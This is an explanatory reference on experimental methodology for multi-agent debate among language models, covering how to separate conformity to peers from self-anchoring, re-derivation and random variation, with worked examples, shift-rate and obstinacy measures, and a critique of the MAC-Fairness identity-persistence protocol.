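# Separating conformity from self-anchoring in multi-agent tests of language models: withholding memory, hiding authorship and showing only the last round

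## Why an agent keeps or changes its answer

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again, often over several rounds. Each agent is one language model with its own instructions, called once per round. Some researchers run debates to get better answers, in the hope that agents will correct each other's mistakes. Others want to learn how readily a model gives way to its peers and how firmly it holds to an earlier answer. They have to infer the cause from whether an agent changed or kept its answer, and quite different causes can produce the same result.

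In a simple example, two agents built on the same model answer a multiple-choice question with options A to D. In Round 0, Agent 1 answers A and Agent 2 answers B, without seeing each other's responses. In Round 1, each agent receives the question again with both Round 0 responses, each containing a letter and a short reason. Agent 1 switches to B, and Agent 2 keeps B.

Agent 1 may have switched to B without giving in to Agent 2. It may have switched because B came with a good argument, or for reasons unrelated to Agent 2. Agent 2 may also have repeated its answer by chance, as a die can show a four twice, rather than by holding to its earlier choice.

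### What an agent remembers

A language model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next and works only from the text it receives each time. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and under the default described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full conversation with every request. Both companies also offer to store the conversation, so that the developer sends only the new message and the company adds the earlier ones. OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as input each time, which suggests that the model reads them again.

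An agent's "memory" in a debate is text that the experimenter or their software has put back into the prompt. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that any apparent persistence in a language-model agent depends on how somebody curates, summarises or appends its earlier outputs. In the example, Agent 2 can "remember" answering B only if the Round 1 prompt contains that answer and something that ties it to Agent 2. This can be a label such as "your previous answer" or the position of the text, since model interfaces reserve a role, usually named "assistant", for the model's own turns.

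An experimenter can also attribute to a model an answer it never gave. Anthropic's interface, for example, accepts earlier assistant messages written by the developer. In one experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o a prior answer in 500 cases. The assigned answer matched GPT-4o's real answer in only 253 of them. In the other 247, any tendency to keep the prior answer was a response to text that GPT-4o had not written.

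### Causes of a switch or a stay

At least eight causes can lie behind what the two agents did, and several may act at once.

1. A peer's argument. Agent 1 reads the reason for B, and the reason makes B the likelier answer. The reason need not be sound. In the same 500 cases, which Hao and colleagues had picked because GPT-4o looked susceptible in them, the model adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw the answer alone and 87.0% of the time when a plausible but false line of reasoning came with it.

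2. A peer's bare answer. The letter B can pull an agent towards it with no reason attached. Experimenters can vary this separately from the argument: the prompts in *Herd Behavior* (2025) include one version that gives only what each peer thinks the answer is, and another that adds a "because".

3. Deference to a source label. The prompt may attribute B to an expert, or to an agent of a certain kind. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six models the same wrong answer under different labels. Attributing it to a panel of expert professors made the models abandon correct answers more often, by 12.9 percentage points, than the same answer with no speaker at all. A plain label such as "Person 1" brought no such increase. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews further studies in which agents took over wrong answers more often from sources described as similar to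 themselves.

4. Self-anchoring. Agent 2 sees a response marked as its own and repeats the answer for that reason. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found such an effect in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview: the models' confidence in an answer rose because they had chosen it, and they then resisted changing it.

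5. Re-derivation. Agent 2 works through the question afresh and reaches B again, because the same model with the same question tends to end up in the same place. This needs no memory. In the record of answers it looks exactly like self-anchoring.

6. The wording of the request. "Answer again" and "reconsider your answer" are different prompts, and Hao and colleagues found that the request to reconsider nearly doubled the share of changed answers with no peer in sight.

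7. The order of the responses. An agent may lean towards whichever response comes first or last in the prompt. How much this matters seems to depend on the task and the model. Hao and colleagues saw little effect of peer order on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but a designer can't assume the same elsewhere.

8. Random variation between calls. Models usually draw each token by chance from a probability distribution, so one prompt can return A now and B a minute later; on GPQA-Diamond, identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of the pairs that Hao and colleagues compared.

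Conformity means moving to an answer because peers gave it. It includes deferring to a label and being swayed by a peer's answer given without an argument. Whether it also includes following a good argument is partly a matter of taste, since most people would call that learning. If B is the right answer, the designer of a debate hopes Agent 1 will switch to it, but the usual measures still count the switch as conformity.

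### Shift rate, conformity and obstinacy

These measures go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one student among others whom he had told to give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. His 123 subjects went along with the group in 36.8% of their selections, though people judging such lines in ordinary circumstances err less than 1% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found 33%. When only one person opposed Asch's subjects, their error rate was just 3.6%, so a test with two agents differs somewhat from the original experiment.

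Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, applied Asch's set-up to language models. They let a model answer a question alone, then asked it again after six peers had all given wrong answers. Their conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone that it then got wrong after the peers had answered. Among the largest models of five families, the rate ranged from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 to 39.7% for Gemma 2. Asch could attribute nearly all of the errors to the group because the lines were so easy to judge. The same inference is not safe for hard reasoning questions, because a model may well get one right on the first try and wrong on the second without any influence from peers.

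In a debate the peers are not actors with a script, and often nobody cares which answer is correct. The measures therefore start from disagreement. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, use the shift rate: among cases where two agents disagreed in the previous round, the share in which one now gives the other's previous answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, define a conformity measure and pair it with obstinacy, the share in which the agent repeats its own previous answer. Write own(t) for the agent's answer in round t and peer(t) for the peer's:

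```
shift rate = P( own(t) = peer(t−1)  |  own(t−1) ≠ peer(t−1) )

conformity = E[ 1{own(t) = peer(t−1)}  |  own(t−1) ≠ peer(t−1) ]

obstinacy  = E[ 1{own(t) = own(t−1)}   |  own(t−1) ≠ peer(t−1) ]
```

The vertical bar means "given that". The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. E takes the average, which here is the share of cases where the statement is true. The shift rate and the conformity measure are therefore the same number, the share of answers that match. Neither formula measures why the answers match, so "conformity" is too strong a name.

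Ten invented cases show how the counting works.

| Case | Agent, Round 0 | Peer, Round 0 | Agent, Round 1 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | shift |
| 2 | A | B | A | own answer repeated |
| 3 | B | A | A | shift |
| 4 | A | A | A | left out (no disagreement) |
| 5 | C | A | A | shift |
| 6 | A | D | A | own answer repeated |
| 7 | B | C | D | third answer |
| 8 | A | B | B | shift |
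| 9 | B | B | C | left out (no disagreement) |
| 10 | D | A | D | own answer repeated |

Cases 4 and 9 are excluded because the agents agreed, which leaves eight. The agent moved to the peer's answer in four of them, so the shift rate is 4/8 = 0.50. It repeated its own answer in three, so obstinacy is 3/8 = 0.375. Counting every changed answer would give six out of ten, but that would include case 7, where the agent chose an answer neither agent had given, and case 9, where it left an answer its peer shared. In case 9 the agent switched to C although nobody in the prompt was arguing for it, so something other than a peer's answer caused the change.

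Shift rate and obstinacy sum to one only if agents never choose a third answer. In the table they add up to 0.875, because the agent chooses a third answer in case 7, which accounts for the other 0.125. Real agents often do the same. Choi and colleagues measured both rates in ordinary debates, where each response is labelled as the agent's own or a peer's. With GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA questions, conformity was 0.359 and obstinacy 0.319, so the agent took neither side in almost a third of the disagreements. With Qwen-32B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the figures were 0.696 and 0.304, which leaves no third answers.

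A low shift rate is therefore poor evidence of firmness. Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics and Mistral-7B on medical questions had nearly the same shift rates in these debates, with conformity of 0.386 and 0.404. But Mistral-7B repeated its own answer more than twice as often, with obstinacy of 0.486 compared with 0.217 for Llama-8B. A test should report both conformity and obstinacy, and preferably the share of third answers as well.

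### What goes wrong when the causes stay mixed

Suppose the two agents in the example have no memory and don't influence each other. Every call returns A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, whatever else is in the prompt. The agents will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, and in half of those Agent 1 will have answered A.

When Agent 1 starts from A and its peer from B, Agent 1 repeats A in the next round with probability 0.8 and gives B with probability 0.2. When the starting answers are reversed, it repeats B with probability 0.2 and gives A with probability 0.8. Over all disagreements, the shift rate is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, and obstinacy is also 0.5. The model therefore appears to give way to its peer half the time, even though no agent has influenced any other.

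Selecting cases by whether the agent's first answer was correct makes the problem worse. Suppose A is the correct answer. A researcher who looks only at agents that began with a correct answer, as many conformity tests do, finds an obstinacy of 0.8, so the model looks stubborn. Another researcher, who looks only at agents that began with a wrong answer, finds a shift rate of 0.8 and concludes that the model is compliant, or perhaps open to correction. Both results come from the same model, and neither researcher's description of it is correct.

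Opposing biases can also cancel out in the shift rate. Kumaran and colleagues found that models that tended to keep their own choices also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those choices. A model with strong biases in both directions could have the same moderate shift rate as a model with neither bias, but the two would behave very differently if a designer removed the labels or the history.

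This also happens outside toy numerical examples. When Hu and Qu removed the speaker from their prompts but kept the wrong answer, most of the apparent conformity remained. Misdiagnosing the cause also leads to the wrong fix. Someone who believes that agents are too compliant may instruct them to think independently. When Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

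Three restrictions on what an agent can read are meant to separate the causes. Stateless agents have none of their own conversation history in the prompt in any round. An unmarked transcript shows the earlier responses without marking which one the agent wrote. Previous-round-only visibility limits that transcript to the latest round. Tang and colleagues apply all three in MAC-Fairness, their test of whether a model's behaviour in conversation depends on demographic identity. None of these restrictions rules out re-derivation or random variation, since both can occur without a memory or a transcript. Measuring them takes a separate run in which the agent answers again without seeing any peer's response.

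## A protocol that applies all three restrictions

Tang and colleagues built MAC-Fairness to test whether a language model treats people differently because of race, age or gender. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that yields a score, but Tang and colleagues found that such scores depend heavily on how the prompt is laid out. They tested a small model, Ministral 3 (3B), on the disability questions in BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. It scored −0.136 with one prompt and +0.012 with another, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is unbiased, so even the direction of the bias changed. MAC-Fairness instead uses benchmark questions to start a conversation between two agents, and measures how often each gives up its answer for the other's.

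### One conversation, step by step

Both agents run on the same model but have different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the question. The identity agent's prompt presents it as either a human or an AI, and can also give it a demographic (Black, White, Older, Young, Female or Male) and an occupation such as teacher or farmer. The baseline agent's prompt always presents it as an AI with no demographic or occupation.

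*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) gives this example of a BBQ question: Maria and Paul often go to the gym together; who is weak? The options are Maria, Paul and "undetermined". The correct answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't indicate who is weak. A conversation about it would run as follows.

1. In Round 0, each agent receives its system prompt and the question. It writes its reasons first and then its answer, without seeing the other agent's response.
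2. The software copies both responses into a part of the prompt headed "Previous Discussion", with no sign of which agent wrote which.
3. In Round 1, the software calls each agent afresh with its system prompt, the question and the previous discussion.
4. The Round 1 responses then replace the Round 0 responses in the prompt, and the next round begins. From Round 2 on, neither agent can see what anyone wrote in Round 0.
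5. The researchers compute each agent's shift rate from one round to the next.

Suppose the identity agent answers Maria in Round 0 and the baseline agent answers Paul. In Round 1 the identity agent reads an argument for Maria and an argument for Paul, without being told that the first is its own. If it answers Paul, it has shifted. If it answers "undetermined", it has also dropped its earlier answer, but this doesn't raise the shift rate, so MAC-Fairness treats it as persistence.

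The researchers run each conversation in two versions. In one, the previous discussion contains no information about identity. In the other, it shows the baseline agent the identity agent's demographic, which can also reveal who wrote what. In both versions, the identity agent has no memory of its earlier answers, but the software resends the system prompt with its identity instructions every round.

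### Reasons for the restrictions

Tang and colleagues make the agents stateless and leave the transcript unmarked, both to keep self-anchoring from mixing with the effect of the assigned identity. They argue that with both restrictions in place, any remaining persistence comes from the identity and from the interaction with the peer.

Their main reason for showing only the previous round is similar. If agents could read the whole conversation, a difference in Round 5 might come from anything that happened in Rounds 0 to 4. When agents see only the latest round, each round is a fresh decision about the current state of the discussion, and the researchers can change the identity label while keeping everything else fixed. The rounds are still not independent, because earlier rounds influence which answers and disagreements reach the latest one.

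Showing only the last round also limits how many different conversations the researchers have to test. Suppose they vary only one thing in each round, such as whether a peer's identity is visible. With full history, every sequence of choices gives the agent a different conversation to read. There are 2ⁿ sequences after *n* rounds, which makes 32 after five rounds and 1,024 after ten. If the choice applies to both agents separately, ten rounds give 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Tang and colleagues leave the question of how effects build up over a conversation to future work.

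The protocol uses the same model for both agents so that a difference in behaviour cannot come from a difference between models. This also affects which questions count towards the shift rate. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 95% of the time, two copies will disagree in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. If the model gives that answer only 60% of the time, they will disagree in 48%. Questions on which the model is this unsure therefore contribute about five times as many cases to the shift rate, and on these questions an agent is also most likely to change its answer without a peer's influence.

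### Shift rates as differences

Two agents that ignore each other can have a shift rate of 0.5, so Tang and colleagues always compare two shift rates from the same model, under conditions that differ in one respect, and report the difference. This suits the fairness question, which is whether identity changes behaviour, not how compliant a model is in general. It should also remove anything common to both conditions, such as the model's general tendency to change its answer.

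For persistence, the comparison is between an identity agent with a demographic and the same agent without one. Write λ_iden for the identity agent's shift rate:

```
effect of "Black" on the identity agent's shift rate

  =  λ_iden( demographic = Black, identities hidden )
   − λ_iden( demographic = none,  identities hidden )
```

Everything else, including whether the prompt presents the agent as a human or an AI, is the same in both terms. If the first rate is 0.42 and the second is 0.50, the effect is −0.08. A negative number means the agent with the demographic adopted its peer's answer less often, which Tang and colleagues call greater position persistence.

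For receptiveness, meaning how readily the baseline agent adopts the identity agent's answer, they subtract twice. Write λ_base for the baseline agent's shift rate:

```
reveal contrast for Black  =  λ_base( peer is Black, revealed ) − λ_base( peer is Black, hidden )

reveal contrast for White  =  λ_base( peer is White, revealed ) − λ_base( peer is White, hidden )

effect of revealing Black rather than White  =  contrast for Black − contrast for White
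```

The hidden runs matter because an agent instructed to be Black may write different arguments from one instructed to be White, and the baseline agent could respond to those arguments without knowing anything about the writer. Subtracting the hidden run's result removes this effect and leaves the response to the disclosure.

### What Tang and colleagues found

The experiment covers eight open-weight models: Ministral 3 in two sizes, Qwen3 in two sizes, Phi-4, Phi-4 Mini, GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 3.3. They range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in wide use. Tang and colleagues left out three other models because, on some questions, they needed too many retries to answer in the required format.

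The questions come from three fairness benchmarks, with 1,800 from BBQ, 2,000 from Difference-Awareness and 2,000 from Discrim-Eval. The full experiment produced 8 million transcripts, which is plausible if it combined every setting with every other. Seven demographic settings (counting "none"), six occupational settings, two settings for human or AI, and two for revealed or hidden make 168 combinations. Multiplying 168 by 5,800 questions and 8 models gives about 7.8 million transcripts.

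Tang and colleagues put most weight on effects that were statistically significant on all three benchmarks. The table shows how many there were. The number of combinations in each comparison is the number of models times the number of demographics or demographic pairs, doubled if the comparison covers both human and AI versions of the identity agent.

| Comparison | Combinations | Significant on all three benchmarks | Direction |
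|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: any demographic against none (human version) | 48 | 10 | more persistence in all 10 |
| Persistence: Black, Older or Female against White, Young or Male (human version) | 24 | 6 | more persistence in all 6 |
| Receptiveness: revealing Black, Older or Female rather than White, Young or Male | 48 | 3 | more receptive in all 3 |
| Receptiveness: revealing any demographic against none | 96 | 1 | less receptive |

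Therefore, whenever a demographic affected persistence on all three benchmarks, the agent assigned that demographic switched to its peer's answer less often. Most of these effects came from "Black" and "Older", and they appeared mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. Race had such effects whether the prompt presented the agent as a human or as an AI, but age had them only in the human version. In about four fifths of the combinations, no effect held on all three benchmarks, so it would be too broad to say that assigning an identity makes models stubborn.

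Revealing a peer's identity had few effects. The three in the third row all come from GLM 4.7 Flash, which was more receptive to a peer revealed as Black than to one revealed as White. In the human version, it was also more receptive to a peer revealed as female than to one revealed as male. The one effect in the last row comes from Qwen3 (30B), which was less receptive to a peer revealed as "Older". In a separate comparison of human and AI peers, Phi-4 Mini was less receptive to an "Older" peer when that peer was presented as human.

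### What subtraction does not remove

Subtraction removes whatever is the same in both conditions. The identity agent's system prompt differs between them, and it may change which answer the agent gives when it is alone as well as how it deals with a peer.

To see why this matters, split the shift rate for a demographic *d* into two parts. Let r(d) be the shift rate the agent would have if it answered again without seeing its peer's response, and let s(d) be whatever the peer's response adds to it or takes away:

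```
λ(d) = r(d) + s(d)

λ(d) − λ(none) = [ r(d) − r(none) ] + [ s(d) − s(none) ]
```

Tang and colleagues report the left-hand side of the second line, but the last bracket measures social influence. The two are equal only if r(d) = r(none), that is, if the assigned identity has no effect on how the agent answers when nobody is trying to influence it.

The following calculation is this reference's own and uses invented numbers. A question has two possible answers, A and B. Both agents are stateless, draw a new answer in each round and ignore each other. The baseline agent gives A with probability 0.6. The identity agent gives A with probability 0.6 without a demographic and 0.8 with one. The table covers 1,000 conversations of each kind from Round 0 to Round 1.

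| | No demographic (A with 0.6) | Demographic (A with 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity agent starts with A, baseline with B | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 240 | 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 320 |
| Identity agent starts with B, baseline with A | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 240 | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 120 |
| All disagreements | 480 | 440 |
| Identity agent moves from A to B | 240 × 0.4 = 96 | 320 × 0.2 = 64 |
| Identity agent moves from B to A | 240 × 0.6 = 144 | 120 × 0.8 = 96 |
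| All shifts | 240 | 160 |
| Shift rate | 240 / 480 = 0.50 | 160 / 440 = 0.364 |

The difference is 0.364 − 0.50 = −0.136. MAC-Fairness would report that the demographic made the agent more persistent, although neither agent was influenced by the other. With the demographic, the agent starts from A in 320 of the 440 disagreements, and it usually draws A again because it now strongly favours A. None of the three restrictions prevents this re-derivation.

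The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If the identity agent gives A with probability *p* and the baseline agent with probability *q*, then

```
shift rate = p(1 − p) / [ p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ]
```

The rate is exactly 0.5 when *p* equals *q*, as it does without a demographic. The next table shows what happens when an identity changes *p* but not *q*.

| Identity agent gives A with probability | Shift rate if baseline gives A with 0.6 | Shift rate if baseline gives A with 0.8 |
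|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.235 |
| 0.4 | 0.462 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.553 |
| 0.8 | 0.364 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.214 | 0.346 |

The shift rate exceeds 0.5 only when *p* lies between 0.5 and *q*, meaning that the identity makes the agent less sure of the answer it already preferred without reversing the preference. The rate falls if the identity makes the agent surer of that answer or switches its preference to the other one. An identity could therefore favour A on some questions and B on others and still seem to make the agent more persistent on both. All ten significant results in MAC-Fairness point to more persistence, but this is weak evidence for a social effect, because changes in the answers the agent gives on its own could produce the same pattern.

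Checking average answers might not reveal the problem. Suppose the identity raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8 on half of the questions and lowers it to 0.4 on the other half. The agent still answers A 60% of the time overall, but the pooled shift rate is (0.16 + 0.24) / (0.44 + 0.52) = 0.417, again with no influence between the agents.

The receptiveness measure is much less exposed to this problem because it compares revealed with hidden runs for the same peer, and the baseline agent's system prompt never changes. If two agents ignored each other, their shift rates would be the same in both kinds of run and the reveal contrast would be zero. Tang and colleagues report 12 effects on persistence when they compare a demographic with none, counting both human and AI versions, but only one effect on receptiveness in the equivalent comparison. They infer that identity has a robust effect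 on how agents hold their own positions but that a peer's identity matters less. Another possible explanation is that only the persistence measure picks up changes in solo answers. The published comparisons are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and both may be partly true.

### Two replies, and how far they reach

Tang and colleagues can reply that the correct answers to their questions never depend on who the agent is supposed to be. A Black teacher and a White farmer have the same grounds for saying that it is impossible to tell whether Maria or Paul is stronger, so any systematic difference in behaviour is unequal treatment, whatever its cause. This is a good defence of MAC-Fairness as a test of fairness, because a model has a problem if an assigned identity changes its behaviour when it should not, even if no peer was involved.

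It is a weaker defence of the claim that the agent holds its position more firmly, because the model's answer may depend on identity even when the correct answer does not. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models with 19 assigned personas on 24 datasets, with no peers in the conversation, and found that personas changed how well the models reasoned. The effect varied by model, demographic group and dataset.

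Luz de Araujo and Roth found the same kind of dependence on BBQ itself. They gave seven models 162 personas, asked each question once without discussion, and compared the results with those for 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant". The personas changed the answers more than the paraphrases did, so sensitivity to wording doesn't fully explain the effect. The models also tended to pick the person who shared their assigned identity. On ambiguous questions about something negative, the "black person" persona chose a Black person 5.0 percentage points more often than the average persona did, while the "white person" persona chose a White person 0.5 points more often. For "woman" and "man", the figures were 10.0 and 7.7 points.

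"Black" thus changed solo answers more than "White", and "woman" more than "man", which is the same order Tang and colleagues found for persistence. This suggests but doesn't prove that solo answers explain the result. Luz de Araujo and Roth used older models, such as GPT-4 and Mixtral, and showed them the answer options, which MAC-Fairness does not. They also had no age personas to compare with "Older". And a preference for one's own group could raise the shift rate instead of lowering it if the model was nearly certain of "undetermined", because the preference would make it less certain.

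How often the models chose the "unknown" option also varied by persona, with a gap between the highest and lowest rates of 9.2 points for GPT-4 and 45.7 for GPT-3.5. In MAC-Fairness, an agent that switches from Maria to "undetermined" while its peer argues for Paul counts towards persistence. An identity that makes a model more cautious could therefore also make it appear more persistent.

The other possible reply is that the effects Tang and colleagues emphasise were replicated on three benchmarks with different purposes and question formats. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation. If each benchmark had a 5% chance of giving a false positive, independently of the others, a combination with no real effect would appear to show one on all three about once in 8,000 tries. Replication also makes it less likely that an effect comes from a quirk of one benchmark. But it does not separate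 two causes that both occur on every benchmark. If "Black" in the system prompt changes a model's solo answers on BBQ, it may well change them on the other two, and the same misleading difference would then appear three times.

### Fixing the first answers

To study persona effects, Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, wrote each agent's first response in advance so that the persona could not affect it. In one task, two agents discussed science questions from GPQA, one starting from a correct answer and the other from an incorrect one. In another, one agent tried to talk the other out of its stance on a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras. The researchers ran every case in both directions so that each persona started equally often from either side.

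This balance solves much of the redraw problem. If an agent ignores its peer, gives A with probability *p*, and starts from A and B equally often, it keeps its answer in ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ of cases, whatever *p* is. With only two possible answers, a persona that changes only the agent's preference between them therefore cannot change its average persistence. In MAC-Fairness it can, because the persona also influences the agent's starting answer.

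Li and colleagues measure insistence, the share of cases in which the agent does not adopt its peer's position. Like the persistence measure in MAC-Fairness, it counts an agent that moves to a third answer as having kept its position. Some of their results for the science questions, with one round of discussion and a peer without a persona, are below.

| Insistence (%) | No persona | Woman | Man | White | Black |
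|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 45.6 |

The four personas made DeepSeek-V3 more insistent and Gemini 1.5 Pro less so. GPT-4o became more insistent when the persona specified a gender and less insistent when it specified a race. Tang and colleagues' finding that significant effects always go towards persistence therefore does not extend to these models and this set-up. Li and colleagues conclude that men and White personas are less insistent, which resembles the asymmetry in MAC-Fairness, but not consistently. In the persuasion task, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more insistent as a man than as a woman (63.0% against 60.4%) and slightly more so as a White person than as a Black person (69.1% against 67.4%).

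The persuasion task offers better evidence that a persona can change how an agent responds to others. Insistence for Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 61.7% without a persona to 70.0% with a trans man persona. The task has only two stances, so a simple change of preference between them would cancel out in that comparison. But self-anchoring would not, because the agents in this study see the full message history, which shows them which statement is theirs. Some personas may make a model more likely to stick to a statement because it is its own, rather than less influenced by another agent's.

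Li and colleagues also measured each persona's accuracy on the science questions without interaction. They found little variation and concluded that the differences in insistence and trustworthiness came from the interaction. Their main example is Gemini 1.5 Pro, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points between gender personas while trustworthiness (how often a peer adopted the persona's answer) varied by 10.8. The results for the other two models support this conclusion less well. For GPT-4o, solo accuracy varied by 5.0 points across gender personas, but insistence varied by only 2.1 and trustworthiness by 1.3. For DeepSeek-V3, accuracy with a gender persona differed from accuracy without a persona by 18.0 points on average.

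Such a gap matters because the science questions have four options, so the cancellation no longer holds. An agent that ignores its peer adopts the peer's answer in ½(*p* + *w*) of cases, where *p* is its chance of giving the correct answer and *w* its chance of giving the particular wrong answer in play. If a persona lowered *p* by 18 points and the agent gave one of the two remaining wrong answers instead, its measured insistence would rise by 9 points without any social effect. By comparison, gender personas changed DeepSeek-V3's insistence by only 3.4 points on average. Average accuracy can also stay the same while answers to individual questions change, so finding equal accuracy would be only a partial control.

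### A no-peer control for each identity

The remedy is to measure r(d) rather than assume it is constant. For each identity, the experimenter asks the agent the same question again without showing it any peer's response, and computes the shift rate as if this were the Round 1 answer. The experimenter then subtracts this control rate from the ordinary shift rate for that identity before comparing identities.

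In the invented example, the control shift rate is 0.50 without a demographic and 0.364 with one. Subtracting these from the ordinary shift rates gives zero in both cases, which is correct for agents that ignore each other. If the ordinary rate with the demographic had been 0.30, subtracting the control rate would give 0.30 − 0.364 = −0.064. The uncorrected comparison, 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, would overstate the social effect by a factor of about three.

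Each identity needs its own control, since the question is whether r(d) differs between identities. The control rate should also be measured on the model being tested, because it varies widely between models. When Hao and colleagues asked agents to reconsider without seeing any peer, GPT-4o changed 37.0% of its answers to questions its agents had disagreed on from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% and Qwen3-Plus 74.1%.

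For MAC-Fairness, a basic version of the control might need no new model calls, because the Round 0 prompt is the same whether the researchers later reveal or hide the agent's identity. If they drew the Round 0 answers separately for the two versions, they already have two independent solo answers from the same identity agent to the same question. The second could serve as the no-peer answer for the first, at least for the step from Round 0 to Round 1. Comparing the two would show how much of the reported persistence comes from what the identity agent answers alone, but not how much comes from the different wording of a later round.

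## Withholding the agent's memory of its own answer

A no-peer control does not show whether the agent would have changed its answer more often if it had not seen its previous one. To test this, an experimenter has to vary what the Round 1 prompt contains about the Round 0 answer. One option is to give the agent no memory of that answer, but "no memory" can mean several things.

### Four levels of memory

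In the two-agent example, Agent 1 answered A in Round 0 and Agent 2 answered B. The table gives four versions of Agent 2's Round 1 prompt, each starting with the question and its options.

| Level | Sample prompt for Agent 2 | What can keep Agent 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | "Another agent answered A. Which option is correct?" | Re-derivation and random variation |
| Unmarked | "Answers from the previous round: A, B. Which option is correct?" | The same, plus the pull of seeing B (and any argument for it) in the prompt |
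| Marked | "You previously answered B. Another agent answered A. Which option is correct?" | The same, plus self-anchoring to a response with the agent's label |
| Own turn | An earlier assistant message contains "The answer is B, because …", and a new user message contains "Another agent answered A. Which option is correct?" | The same, plus any effect of the assistant role and of the agent's full earlier reasoning |

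At every level, the peer's answer pulls Agent 2 towards A, and the wording of the request can matter. The order of the responses can matter only when the prompt contains both answers.

Only the own-turn level needs a conversation history. A stateless agent can be at any of the other three levels, so calling an agent "stateless" does not specify what information it has about its earlier answer. The agents in MAC-Fairness are at the unmarked level, because the previous discussion includes their own response without a label. Hao and colleagues also make a separate call for each answer, but their Round 1 prompts include a line that begins "Your previous round answer", so their agents are at the marked level.

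Skipping a level when comparing two prompts can exaggerate self-anchoring. Suppose Agent 2, asked alone, answers B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4, so the odds of B are 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that seeing an answer in the prompt doubles the odds of that answer, whoever gave it, and that marking it as the agent's own then triples those doubled odds.

| Level | Odds of B against A | Chance of repeating B |
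|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Unmarked | 1.5 × 2 / 2 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Marked | 1.5 × 2 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 | 82% |

The absent and marked levels differ by 39 points. Of these, 17 come from putting B back into the prompt and would appear even if the agent had no idea whose answer it was. The other 22 come from ownership. A researcher who compares only these two levels may attribute all 39 points to self-anchoring. To isolate ownership, the experimenter has to keep the answer in the prompt and change only its stated author.

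### Showing, hiding and reattributing the answer

Kumaran and colleagues made both comparisons. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its answer. They then repeated the question in a second call, where the model's own turn either showed its answer ("My answer is b") or hid it ("My answer is xx"). The next message gave advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make its advice oppose the first answer, agree with it or consist only of "xx". They tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions, most other models on 500 and o1-preview on 150.

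The table shows how often each model changed its first answer after opposing advice.

| Model | Answer hidden | Answer shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 45.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 34.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 4.1 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 45.6 points |

GPT-4o looks like an exception, but only when the advice opposes its answer. With neutral advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o nearly always followed contrary advice. The high starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B changed its answer almost as often when it was hidden, and that rate fell by more than half when the answer was visible. Self-anchoring that is strong when an agent is alone may nearly disappear when a peer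 disagrees, so its size in one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other.

To test whether ownership mattered, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. The change rate was 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original version, the corresponding averages across all types of advice were 32.5% and 13.1%. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model taking the answer to be its own rather than merely seeing it. The published changes to the prompt are all in the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn. If so, a few words about the answer's origin cancelled the effect of its position. They report this test for only one model.

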